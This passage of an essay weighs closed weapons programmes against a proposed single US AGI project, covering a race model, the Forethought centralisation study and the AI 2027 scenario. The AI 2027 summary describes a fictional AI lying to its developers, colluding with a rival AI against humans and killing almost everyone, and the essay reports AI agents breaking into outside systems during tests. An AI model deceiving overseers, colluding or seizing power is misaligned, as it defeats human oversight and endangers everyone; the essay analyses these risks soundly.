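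Officials blamed contaminated meat. Police shot stray dogs, and inspectors burned meat at checkpoints on the roads into the city. The campaign against bad meat could not have helped much, because the people who died had breathed in the spores, many of them at work. Health workers also gave antibiotics to victims' households and vaccinated most of the eligible adults in the worst-hit district, which may have helped.

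The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records. When reports reached the Western press, American analysts re-examined their satellite images. According to the National Security Archive, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, which was suggestive but not conclusive. In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented figures in the United States that attributed 79 of 96 cases to eating meat and reported 64 deaths. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking for an independent investigation, heard the presentation along with several other specialists. They found the account plausible but wanted more evidence. Even skilled and motivated outsiders could not show that the official account was false while the Soviet government controlled the records.

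The story was discredited only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. Meselson's team arrived in June. They had no hospital files, so they worked from gravestones, interviews, pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies, and a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation.

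The team mapped where each victim had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Of the 66 patients they could place, dead and surviving, 60 were within a strip about four kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The team dated the release from five of the patients, army reservists who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes beside the compound from 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but rarely did so during the rest of the month.

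Meselson and colleagues counted 66 deaths. They left out three people on the government's list because a new examination of preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and they added one unidentified man. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had been released, but could not determine why the spores had escaped.

Thirteen years passed between the release and Yeltsin's statement, and the weapons programme continued for most of that time. It had no competitors, and the state had blocked outside scrutiny. The city's doctors had antibiotics and a vaccine, so they could have provided some distributed defence, but they did not know what to defend against. The state still needed people to cooperate, and they generally did. The pathologists were an important exception, because they kept evidence that the KGB would have wanted. If the programme had automated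 its autopsies, that evidence might not have been preserved.

### Bhopal and the commercial comparison

Private ownership does not prevent disasters of this kind. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas used to make pesticides, escaped from a factory in Bhopal, India. The state government later attributed 3,787 deaths to the leak, nearly sixty times the toll at Sverdlovsk. Other estimates are several times higher. The factory belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, which had run one of the Manhattan Project's uranium plants.

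The factory was losing money, and its managers had cut staff and left safety equipment out of service. Union Carbide says a saboteur caused the leak. Others dispute this, and sabotage would not explain why the equipment was off. Competition did not protect the people living next to the factory, because they did not buy its pesticides and so could not take their business elsewhere. The pressure to save money put them in more danger. Outside scrutiny did not protect them either, because the authorities did not act on the warnings that a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had been publishing since 1982.

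The two disasters differ more in what happened afterwards. Doctors in Bhopal also had to treat people without knowing enough about the gas, but reporters from around the world arrived within days, and nobody could pretend that the deaths had another cause. Openness did not save the people who died that night, and survivors had good reason to think that justice was slow and inadequate. But openness allowed other places to learn from the accident within two years. In 1986 the US Congress passed a law requiring companies to disclose the hazardous chemicals they store.

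### How far the cases generalise

A few cases cannot establish how often closed programmes fail. People remember weapons programmes for spectacular successes or visible disasters, and rarely cite Britain's wartime codebreaking, which ran under similar secrecy and harmed no bystanders. Failures may also be undercounted. The world learned the truth about Sverdlovsk because a government collapsed, and governments that survived may have kept similar accidents hidden. Ord thinks the atomic bomb is among the most informative cases for thinking about AI, but warns against basing expectations too closely on it.

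Advocates of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI also have to allow for the differences between weapons and AI. AI is harder to keep closed because, unlike a bomb, it is useful for nearly everything, so even a secret project would face pressure to share its results with hospitals and businesses. Other differences make a closed AI project look more dangerous. The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk ended by itself because anthrax does not spread from person to person, whereas an AI system that escaped could copy itself. Both weapons programmes also needed large workforces, which included spies, petitioners and pathologists who kept their notes, and a project in which AI did the research would remove most of those people.

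Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that central control also hinders innovation. In Frey's account, the Soviet Union put the first man in space but missed the computer revolution because planners are good at standardised work and bad at exploring when nobody knows what will succeed. Frey contrasts Zelenograd, the centrally controlled Soviet electronics city, with Silicon Valley, where many firms could try different things.

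The history of the atomic bomb partly supports this. Ord describes closed programmes that left simple errors uncorrected for years. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, never discovered the mistake, and had to rely on scarce heavy water for their reactors. The Americans overlooked the right kind of uranium bomb for two years, until the British told them. But central control did not prevent exploration when the goal was clear and the budget almost unlimited. Once the Manhattan Project had enough money, it tried several routes at once, and its two very different types of bomb were ready within days of each other.

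Even if Frey is right that progress would be slower, it doesn't follow that the danger would be greater. Slow progress gives safety researchers more time and makes a permanent lead less likely. But a government that merged companies already far ahead of everyone else would begin with a lead, and might keep it for some time while stagnating. Serious harm also doesn't require rapid innovation. Anthrax from the laboratory at Sverdlovsk killed people in 1979, and this took no breakthrough because anthrax was an old disease.

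## The proposal for a single US government AGI project

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. By December 2026 the government had discussed taking shares in AI companies but had not merged them. The best argument for a merger is that a lone developer has nobody to race. A simple mathematical model supports this, but only if no foreign rival keeps racing.

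### What the Commission recommended

Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report every year on what trade with China means for national security. *Chapter 3 U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), part of that year's report, asks Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI and cloud companies, among others. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, this was the top recommendation of 32. The Commission defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

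The recommendations do not mention AI safety, though one is for an investigation into safety certificates for medical devices and consumer products from China.

Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who had suggested the project, explained it in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). The government would work through contracts with AI companies, as it had for the atomic bomb and the moon landings, and the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. When the interviewer raised the danger that humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken accepted that there were risks along the way but replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, which did not address whether anyone could control it. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice-chair, worried less about a lack of regulation than about complacency while China surged ahead.

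The Commission's report described the US and China as "neck and neck", with the lead depending on the technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Kuiken's case for urgency did not depend on China being ahead. He told Axios that Americans should expect China's progress to surprise them at any time, and should not count on the intelligence agencies to notice it first. This argument is hard to dispute because no report on the state of Chinese research could be evidence against it.

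Kuiken has since become the Commission's vice-chair and Schriver its chair. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published in November 2026, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to trained models.

### What a single project would merge

Companies can work on a government project under contract without merging. DuPont and Union Carbide did this for the Manhattan Project, although one organisation decided what everybody built. Kuiken's description does not specify whether today's AI companies would give up their own research or only take on a very large customer.

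Forethought uses a stricter definition, under which the government would have to merge all the existing projects or shut down all but the leader to centralise AGI development. Either could amount to nationalisation, although Forethought thinks lighter forms of control are more likely. Development counts as centralised if only one project still does pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of data. Companies that must get official approval before a large training run still count as separate projects.

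A full merger would combine the computers, researchers, unpublished methods and trained models of firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. DeepMind is based in London, but Forethought counts it as American because most of its data centres are in the United States.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, proposed a different design. Its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* recommends a series of ambitious national programmes that would pursue AGI in parallel. The government would fund AGI development without having to consolidate it into one project.

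### How far nationalisation had gone by late 2026

President Trump raised the idea of public ownership in June 2026. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take shares. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Anthropic did not take part.

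In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) calls this nationalisation, and suggests that the companies were paying Trump to leave them alone. The government had already taken stakes in Intel and US Steel.

A government that owned 5% of each leading AI developer would receive 5% of any dividends but could not direct their research. The companies would still compete, so stakes of this size would not create a centralised project. They could weaken outside scrutiny, though, because the government would lose money whenever it restrained the companies.

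Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes both government control and government ownership of AI. Thierer observes that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show that they are wrong about AI.

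By autumn some people on the left wanted much more than shares. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few oligarchs cannot be trusted with it. He attacks a bill Anthropic drafted that would have regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. He also complains that the public cannot see into the laboratories, and so cannot tell whether the companies' warnings of extinction are sincere or meant to inflate their share prices.

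This last complaint is about outside scrutiny, which a change of owner would not necessarily provide. Congress in a sense owned the Manhattan Project, but its members could not get into the plutonium plant. Nationalisation would not have to end competition either, since a state can own several firms and let them compete. Advocates of a single project therefore need a further reason to merge the firms, and they usually cite the race to build AGI.

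### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

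A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The term *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team loses when a rival wins safely in its place. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race. If it picks the safety level *s*, the second team has two options.

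- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the second team expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and win. It then expects almost *s* − Δ.

Cutting safety pays if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore go up to Δ/*e* before the second team has a reason to overtake it. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses

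*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team expects a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it stands back. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would also give it an expected payoff of 0.2, so it would gain nothing by overtaking. If the leader had chosen a safety of 0.6, the second team would have expected 0.3 from standing back and nearly 0.4 from overtaking, so it would have overtaken.

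A lone team wins whatever it does, so it can choose *s* = 1 and avoid disaster. Armstrong and colleagues do not work out this case, but it follows from their assumptions and is the mathematical core of the argument for a single project.

They do work out how the chance of disaster changes as more teams join. The table uses their formulas for teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and gives the chance of disaster averaged over those capabilities.

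| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger in every column, so Armstrong and colleagues advise encouraging groups to merge. The one exception they found is when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

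The first column shows a surprising result: the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cannot tell how close the race is has less reason to take risks. This suggests that secrecy does not always add to the danger, although Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can also hinder trust between teams.

The race can also be made safer without merging. In the worked example, either a lead of 0.5 or an enmity of 0.2 would allow the leader complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

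If the United States combined all its developers and China stayed in the race, there would still be two teams. Suppose the American lead is 0.2 and each government regards the other's success as no better than a disaster, so that *e* = 1. Under the same formula, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, which is worse than in a race between two mildly hostile companies with the same lead. The real numbers are unknown, but a national merger brings the safety benefit of having only one team only if no foreign developer is close.

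### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements they did not make to their model. Teams might have only a rough idea of one another's capabilities or dislike some rivals more than others, and the race might unfold over time.

Some other omissions from the model matter more for a state project. In the model, any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. A real project might not know how to make its AI safe at any speed, and if it worked alone it might never find its mistake, as the German physicists never found theirs about graphite. The model also leaves out any reason for a lone team to hurry, and a government project could have many, such as an election or pressure from generals for results.

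The model's largest gap is that it gives the winner a payoff of 1 if its AI works as intended, whatever the winner intends. A project whose leaders used obedient AI to make themselves dictators would therefore receive the full payoff. The model leaves out the public, except insofar as the losing teams mind losing. It is useful for studying accidents caused by haste, which was Armstrong and colleagues' aim, but not for judging whether a single project is safer overall.

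The model also ends when the first AI appears, so other teams' AIs cannot help contain a disaster. It includes no customers, inspectors or regulators who might reward a careful team. Three of the four checks are therefore absent from the start, and competition in the model can only do harm.

### Racing at home

In a Forethought study published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider factors the model omits. They agree that a single project would reduce racing between American developers, but expect the reduction to be modest, because teams inside the project might race one another and regulation might slow separate companies anyway.

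Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies a motive to look for faults in their rivals' systems and to publish safety research so that they look responsible.

Customers who preferred safe products would push in the same direction, but the evidence since then has been discouraging. On the online forum LessWrong, a commenter on the study pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that people, including the commenter, kept using them because they were so capable. A co-author agreed that this was a reason to expect less from consumer pressure, but doubted that a typical government project would do much better.

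Events in 2026 showed that rival companies can agree to slow down without merging. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow its development of AI. OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused the training of its most capable models. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. But any company can break a voluntary promise, and the binding commitments that Forethought's argument relies on were not yet in place. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in the same month.

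### Racing with China

As in the race model, a country with a long lead has time to pause and check its work. Forethought concludes that faster American progress now could therefore reduce racing later. A single project with all the American computing power might pull further ahead of China and then use the extra time for safety.

However, China might respond by merging its own developers, and might do so more efficiently than the United States. It might also try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, or the project could miss ideas that a rival company would have tried.

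A lead over China is useful for safety only if the government is willing to give up some of it by slowing down. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would also find it politically hard to announce a pause just when the technology became dangerous. The Commission's call for a programme "dedicated to racing" illustrates this problem.

Some readers of the study thought Forethought had undervalued slowness. One argued that if a state project would be slow, centralising would give everyone more time to learn how to control AI. This reader cited nuclear fusion, saying that supporters of one large, expensive type of reactor won most of the public funding for half a century, leaving rival designs largely unexplored. Another reader replied that fusion may simply have had to wait for better materials and electronics. One author thought the case for slowness reasonable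 but did not favour delay caused by making everyone less competent, because safety work also needs competence.

A single project would also be easier to stop, as one of the study's authors accepted in the discussion. If its researchers found early signs that an AI was deceiving them, one decision could halt the work while they investigated. With several companies, each would have to be persuaded or compelled to stop, and a company that paused alone might only hand the lead to a competitor.

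### Keeping the models secret

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying to develop it. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from because it would have fewer security systems to defend, more money, and access to the government's best protection.

A single project would also be a more attractive target. Once the United States had combined its AGI efforts, China would have stronger evidence that AGI mattered and might attack sooner, before the defences were ready. A crash programme might also hire many people, any of whom could be a spy. In an example from the discussion, three laboratories with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000.

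Critics replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. One critic supposed that an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. With three projects, the attacker has to divide its effort and its chance against each falls to 33%, but its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. The chance against each would have to fall to about 21% for three projects to be as safe as one. The critic acknowledged that the numbers were made up. The calculation also assumes that the three attacks are independent, and that losing one company's model is as bad as losing the national project's.

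Forethought argues that what matters is whether security is good enough, and one Forethought author expected that the government could protect two to five projects very strongly. If that is right, the government can have most of the security without merging the projects. Neither side had much evidence. Forethought says it could be wrong about security, among other points, and admits it has no special expertise in it.

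Better security would probably do more to keep AI from terrorists and small states than from China, which is among the actors most able to steal it and would have the strongest motive.

### How a merger would concentrate power

After a merger, most of the rival experts who might expose misconduct would work for the project. According to Forethought, the project would also have more resources than any company had before, and it would no longer have to show that its AI served the public better than a competitor's.

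With no competitor to take its customers, the project could withhold its best models from the public. One reader objected that a monopoly has a strong reason to sell, since it can charge far more than its costs. One of the study's authors replied that the project could sell its weaker models at those prices and keep the strongest for itself, which the reader largely accepted. Customers would then pay high prices for the weaker models, and their payments would help widen the gap between those models and the ones the project keeps.

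The project would also grow closer to the government. The president and other officials have limited time, so they have to deal with several companies at some distance, but the same few people could fund a single project, inspect its work and use the results. The project would gain access to the state's other powers, and the project and the government would become less able to restrain each other. Forethought thinks all of this would make a coup easier.

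A merger would remove one of the four checks, domestic competition, and weaken another, outside scrutiny. A third, distributed defence, would depend on whether the project shared its strong models. The fourth, the need for human cooperation, would last only until AI took over the researchers' work.

Forethought acknowledges that designers could build safeguards into a single project, but it had seen no plan that looked strong enough. It worries about enforcement, because somebody would still have to make the project obey the rules once it had become enormously powerful.

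### The verdict and the estimate behind it

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising is "probably net bad", assuming that a merger would do little to reduce the risk of AI takeover or to help the United States develop AGI first. Its firmest advice is to supporters of centralising: "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be." It also thinks that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is much larger than the difference between one project and several.

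Forethought does not think centralisation is inevitable, though some people do and conclude that the government should centralise early and do it well. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Competition law also works against a monopoly. A government that wants AGI for national security can buy it from contractors, as it buys aircraft.

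The most damaging objection came from a reader who found the reasoning sound but thought it depended on a low estimate of the risk of AI takeover. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, and concedes that it has not modelled the trade-off between this risk and the concentration of power. If AI takes over, it hardly matters how power was divided among humans beforehand. The reader did not want the Defense Department to control humanity's future, but preferred almost any human group to an AI that nobody could control.

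A co-author replied that even someone with a much higher estimate could not be sure that centralising would help, because it might intensify the race with China and so make takeover more likely. The co-author added that a human dictatorship is not obviously better than an AI one, since some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

The first part of the reply is right but incomplete. If the risk of takeover is 50%, a merger that cuts it by a tenth removes five percentage points of risk, which might justify a good deal of concentrated power. If the risk is 10%, the same merger removes only one point. But if the merger instead raised the risk by a tenth, the higher estimate would be an equally strong reason to oppose it. A high estimate therefore makes it more important to know how a merger would affect the race, but doesn't show whether that effect would be good or bad. A reader who thinks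 takeover is likely, and that a merger would make it less likely, has good reason to reject Forethought's verdict. The second part of the reply is a disagreement about values, which further research on AI is unlikely to settle.

The estimate may need revision. In the discussion, an author wrote that there was basically no empirical evidence that AI systems seek power by default. Lau and colleagues report that by September 2026, AI companies had disclosed new cases in which AI agents broke into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. These break-ins fall short of an attempt to take over the world, but there is now more evidence of power-seeking than when the author wrote.

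Another commenter argued for fewer projects even without a race, because each additional project adds another chance of disaster. If each project carries an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 14% with three projects and 23% with five. The commenter thought that one bad AI could do more harm than a good one could prevent, because people are easy to kill and threaten.

An author answered that one good project might also save the rest by sharing a method for making AI safe, or by producing convincing evidence that the usual methods were dangerous. Five projects, two of which have solved the problem, may be better than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to their competitors. Both positions depend on whether AI favours attack or defence, and the author conceded that the balance could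 shift towards attack once AI could design weapons that could end the world.

Later in the same discussion, an author who had become more worried about races still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six.

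## AI 2027: losing control of AI inside a closed project

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional history in which an American company builds superintelligence largely in secret and loses control of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. The story illustrates the argument about closed projects in unusual detail but fits it only partly, because the company has American competitors for almost the whole story. The government merges the companies only in the less disastrous of the two endings.

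Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the catastrophic ending first, because it seemed the most plausible, and then a more hopeful one that branches off from the same moment. Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A story this detailed will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, so its account of how things go wrong is more useful than its dates.

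### How the company gets ahead

OpenBrain, the fictional company, is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. Its main foreign rival is DeepCent, a Chinese company. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research, and over the next year the country's best researchers join a group led by DeepCent and pool their data, methods and computers. By August 2027 DeepCent uses almost all of China's AI computing power, but that is only a tenth of the world's total. OpenBrain alone has a fifth, and American companies together have 70%.

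China therefore has the centralised project, while OpenBrain is a private firm with a growing lead. It still has competitors at home, but the competition does little good. In July 2027 the trailing companies release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. They also lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because the President already supports the company. Their releases do push OpenBrain to sell a cheaper version of its internal model, which outside testers find extremely dangerous. Closer competition might have exposed more models to outside scrutiny, but it probably would not have prevented the disaster, because it would also have given OpenBrain another reason to hurry.

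OpenBrain gets ahead by using AI to do AI research. In early 2026 its models speed up algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods) by 50%. By June 2027 they speed it up tenfold. In September a model called Agent-4 makes about a year's worth of progress every week.

This makes human cooperation less necessary. By June most of the staff have nothing useful to add, although removing all of them would still halve the pace of research. When the government demands security clearances, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some employees who sympathise with AI safety, because it fears they will leak information. It can do without them because AI does most of the work. Staff are still something of a check, since their protests later stop the White House from replacing the chief executive. If OpenBrain had still needed the people it dismissed, more sceptics would have been inside when the warning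 signs appeared. They might have kept working anyway, as most of the scientists on the Manhattan Project did.

### What outsiders know

In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. The only people who know what it can do are its developers, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and Chinese spies. China steals the model in February. OpenBrain had promised to show Britain's AI Safety Institute its models before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the British learn nothing about Agent-2.

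The delays are short. Agent-3 exists for about four months before the public gets the cheaper version. But when research runs at ten times its normal speed, four months contain more than three years of ordinary algorithmic progress. A delay that was tolerable when people did the research can leave outsiders studying an old model from which they can learn little about the current one.

Agent-4 is misaligned: its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, and could reward honesty only where someone could check the answer. Only about ten people on the project have real experience with misalignment. The safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and ask the company to stop using it until they understand it. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent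 is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. The decision that follows is therefore not secret, so the story is not a simple case of a closed project. But outsiders have only the memo, cannot examine Agent-4 to check whether it is right, and have no say in what happens next. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, which the worried researchers have to persuade.

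Distributed defence is also missing, because only China has AI comparable to OpenBrain's. By 2028 DeepCent's AI is the only one that understands what OpenBrain's is doing, but it is also misaligned, and the two agree to support each other against humans. As in the earlier "Take-off" scenario, a second powerful AI does not help people who cannot trust it. Trustworthy AI held by many groups might have helped. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has objected that AI 2027 underestimates other people's defences.

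### The vote

The committee in *AI 2027* sees the same evidence in both endings, but it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, because two members vote differently.

If the committee continues, OpenBrain makes quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. Officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice and give it a growing role in the armed forces to keep up with China. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace deal under which a jointly designed AI replaces them both. The new AI inherits their goals and kills almost everyone in 2030.

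Rivalry with China drives the vote. The members who want to continue argue that a pause would lose the lead to China, and that lead is small partly because China stole Agent-2. As in the race model discussed earlier, a developer that is barely ahead can't be very cautious without losing its lead. Without competition from DeepCent, these members could only have argued that the evidence against Agent-4 was weak, which is a poor reason to refuse more tests.

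But the US also makes bad decisions that China does not force on it. In November the Chinese government offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, partly because its own researchers have frightened it. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees, and the race continues because the US expects to win it. Outside scrutiny might well have made a difference here, since independent experts with access to the models could have told the President that he was not winning.

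In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain vets several dozen outside researchers and brings them into the project, which multiplies its expertise in alignment by five and reduces groupthink. Within weeks they establish that Agent-4 has been lying, and the company shuts it down. OpenBrain goes back to less capable systems that people can understand better, and builds up from there.

This is the story's clearest support for outside scrutiny, but it is the writers' judgement, not a finding. They based the second ending on what they thought would most likely leave humans in control. They also think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case there would have been no memo and no vote.

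### What the merger does

OpenBrain loses its lead because of the pause. To restore it, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry, to close the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. The companies' leaders cooperate in return for places in the merged project.

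The United States gets a centralised project only after the outside researchers have exposed Agent-4. The merger makes up for the time spent on safety, though it does not itself make the AI safe. This is the story's best argument for centralising. But the merger also has the drawbacks that Forethought predicted. China fears that America's lead will become insurmountable and considers war. Once OpenBrain is ahead again, the President chooses to press for victory instead of using the lead to go slowly.

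The merger also leaves a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials in charge of the world's most powerful AI. A few of them fantasise about taking it over for themselves. They hold back partly because they distrust one another, and the committee lets every member see how the others use the AI. These checks protect people outside the committee only as long as its members disagree. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sums up the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

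### The argument against secret training

Kokotajlo makes the general case in the AI Futures Project essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects that the first company to build AGI will hide it for some months because it fears a public backlash, competitors and being shut down. He also expects the company to tell the President, who would then regard a whistleblower as a traitor, whereas a President who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might stop it.

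The first part of the argument concerns safety. A few dozen people would have to determine whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts for fear of leaks. Kokotajlo compares this safety assessment to the Manhattan Project's check on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but expects an AGI project to rely on fewer calculations and more speculation. An AI with certain faults would hide them and resist correction. In a hurried project, one such fault could cause a catastrophe, and he thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned AI that its developers believe to be safe.

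The second strand assumes they succeed. The same small group would then control an obedient AI far more capable than anyone else's, and could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo thinks even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse it. For instance, they might fear prosecution for risks they had taken earlier and ask the AI how to avoid a trial. He used to think the solution was for good people to build AGI first.

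His remedies are disclosure rules that would apply once a company's AI passed certain tests. The company would have to publish what its best internal models could do and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also have to publish a safety case, a written argument that its systems do not endanger the public. Employees could criticise the safety case openly without the company's permission.

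These measures help more with the first strand than with the second. Thousands of researchers would be far more likely than a few dozen to find a hidden fault, but Kokotajlo admits that the same few people would still make the decisions. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, the whole country reads about the danger and the committee still votes to continue. A better-informed public would notice a seizure of power sooner, but would still need a way to stop it.

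### Whether openness helps rivals and thieves

A company that publishes its internal results tells its competitors what is possible and how far behind they are. A group of ten thousand researchers would probably include some spies. Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he expected it to start a race that the least careful developer would win. He now thinks rivals will race as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out anyway, and points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

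This answer is convincing about China but less so about everyone else. Smaller countries and other American companies lack intelligence services like China's, and might learn a good deal from an announcement. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would find things out sooner, but thinks the leaders of a project would exaggerate the harm.

Kokotajlo's own scenario gives the objection some support. In August 2027 the government catches the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain, and by November the American lead has grown from two months to three, so security evidently has some value. But the spy had been passing on technical knowledge, and he would still protect both that knowledge and the models themselves. A thief would gain much less from a safety case. The list of capabilities is the hardest item to judge, because the public needs it most and competitors would find it useful too.

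### What has changed in the forecast

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction of when AGI would arrive. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026.

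*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then brought forward his median for an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 70–90% of the speed in the scenario. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. These forecasts now assume that nobody slows development down, so they show what is technically feasible rather than what governments and companies will do.

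The update also compares the scenario's version of 2026 with events.

| | Forecast for 2026 | Assessment in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI companies | The government begins to merge them | No sign of it |
| Best Chinese models | About six months behind | About four months behind on one index, but probably more in practice |
| China's share of AI computing power | 12% | Still a reasonable estimate |
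| Security at the leading American company | Good enough to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees | Not yet good enough at Anthropic or OpenAI |

The forecasters graded their own predictions and may have been generous, and their figure for overall pace depends on which measures they include. They do report their failures, the largest of which was that the share of the public naming AI as a major problem had not risen as predicted, although they suspect the survey was a poor measure. This failure could matter for the scenario, because public pressure helps bring about the vote to slow down.

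Kokotajlo and colleagues have also turned to writing about what they think should happen. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and each verifies that the other is complying. A reader objected that the plan never considers the possibility that the American government takes over the AI companies, although the law might allow it and the political motives are strong.

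### Secrecy in late 2026

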